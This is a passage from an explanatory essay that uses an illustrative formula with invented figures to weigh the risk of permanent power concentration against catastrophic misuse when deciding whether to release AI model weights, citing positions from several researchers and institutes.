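People often argue about the first and third of these assumptions, power and harm, but take the one about access for granted. Chatham House, a British policy institute, published the claim that "only" decentralised and democratised access to AI can mitigate the concentration of power. If antitrust law, military safeguards or independent inspections could also mitigate it, restriction would not have to leave *L*₀ so high. And even if the original 5% is frightening, if published weights would lower *L* only to 4.8%, the left side of the formula would be 0.1 points.

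LeCun's argument concerns the right side. He accuses Amodei of exaggerating the dangers of open models in order to stay in control. According to Axios, Anthropic is heading for a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars. But commercial motives on either side of the debate don't show whether *C*₁ − *C*₀ is large or small.

Sceptics can favour openness too, because it has ordinary benefits that the formula leaves out. Princeton Engineering (2024) published an argument that the real dangers of AI are already widespread harms, such as lost jobs for translators and artists. It describes the concentration of power in a few technology companies as perhaps the biggest danger, and open models as an antidote. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* also supports open models, as protection against a government that might interfere with access to information.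 Both arguments apply even if a permanent dictatorship is unlikely.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives one answer at a time, but the right answer may change as models improve. Bengio and colleagues say that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. The following figures, again invented and with *w* at 0.5, show how the verdict could change more than once:

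| What the model can do | *L*₀ − *L*₁ | *C*₁ − *C*₀ | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office and programming work | 0.1 points | 0.01 points | Openness |
| Help a small group make a pathogen | 1 point | 2 points | Restriction |
| Give its only holder power over everyone else | 8 points | 3 points | Openness |

Howard has the last row in mind and Anderljung and colleagues the middle one, so they may disagree less than they seem to. But a model that could give one group power over everyone else would probably also be better at helping people make pathogens. If that raised *C*₁ − *C*₀ to 5 points, restriction would be better in the last row too. People who want to release such a model must therefore show that the danger of lock-in grows faster than the danger of misuse.

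Each danger can also make the other more likely. After an attack, frightened citizens may accept emergency powers that never end. Suppose that openness adds 4 percentage points to the chance of an attack that society survives, and that one in four such attacks leads to permanent emergency rule. *L*₁ then rises from 3% to 4%, and the left side in the worked example falls from 1 point to 0.5. Openness would no longer be better in the case where it adds only 0.5 points to *C*.

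The opposite can also happen. Howard warned that if one organisation held a vast technological advantage, a fight for control of it could trigger the misuse that destroys society. If such struggles added 1 point to *C*₀, restriction would lose its advantage in the case where openness adds 2 points. Someone who estimates each danger separately will miss both effects.

Finally, people disagree about *w*. Some would put it well below 1 because people living under a permanent tyranny might still love their families, enjoy music and find their lives worth living. Extinction would end all of that. Others would put it near 1 because Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe counts both extinction and permanent tyranny as the loss of humanity's long-term potential. If the regime tortured vast numbers of people for millions of years, lock-in could be far worse than extinction, which would put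 *w* above 1.

How bad permanent rule would be also depends on who ruled, which nobody can know in advance. The possibility that the regime might eventually fall should not lower *w*, because *L* covers only rule that is practically impossible to reverse. People who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether to publish the model, because they may choose different values for *w*. If *L*₀ is 5%, *L*₁ is 3% and openness adds 2 percentage points to the chance of the other catastrophe, restriction is better when *w* is 0.5, the two policies tie when it is 1, and openness is better when it is 1.5.
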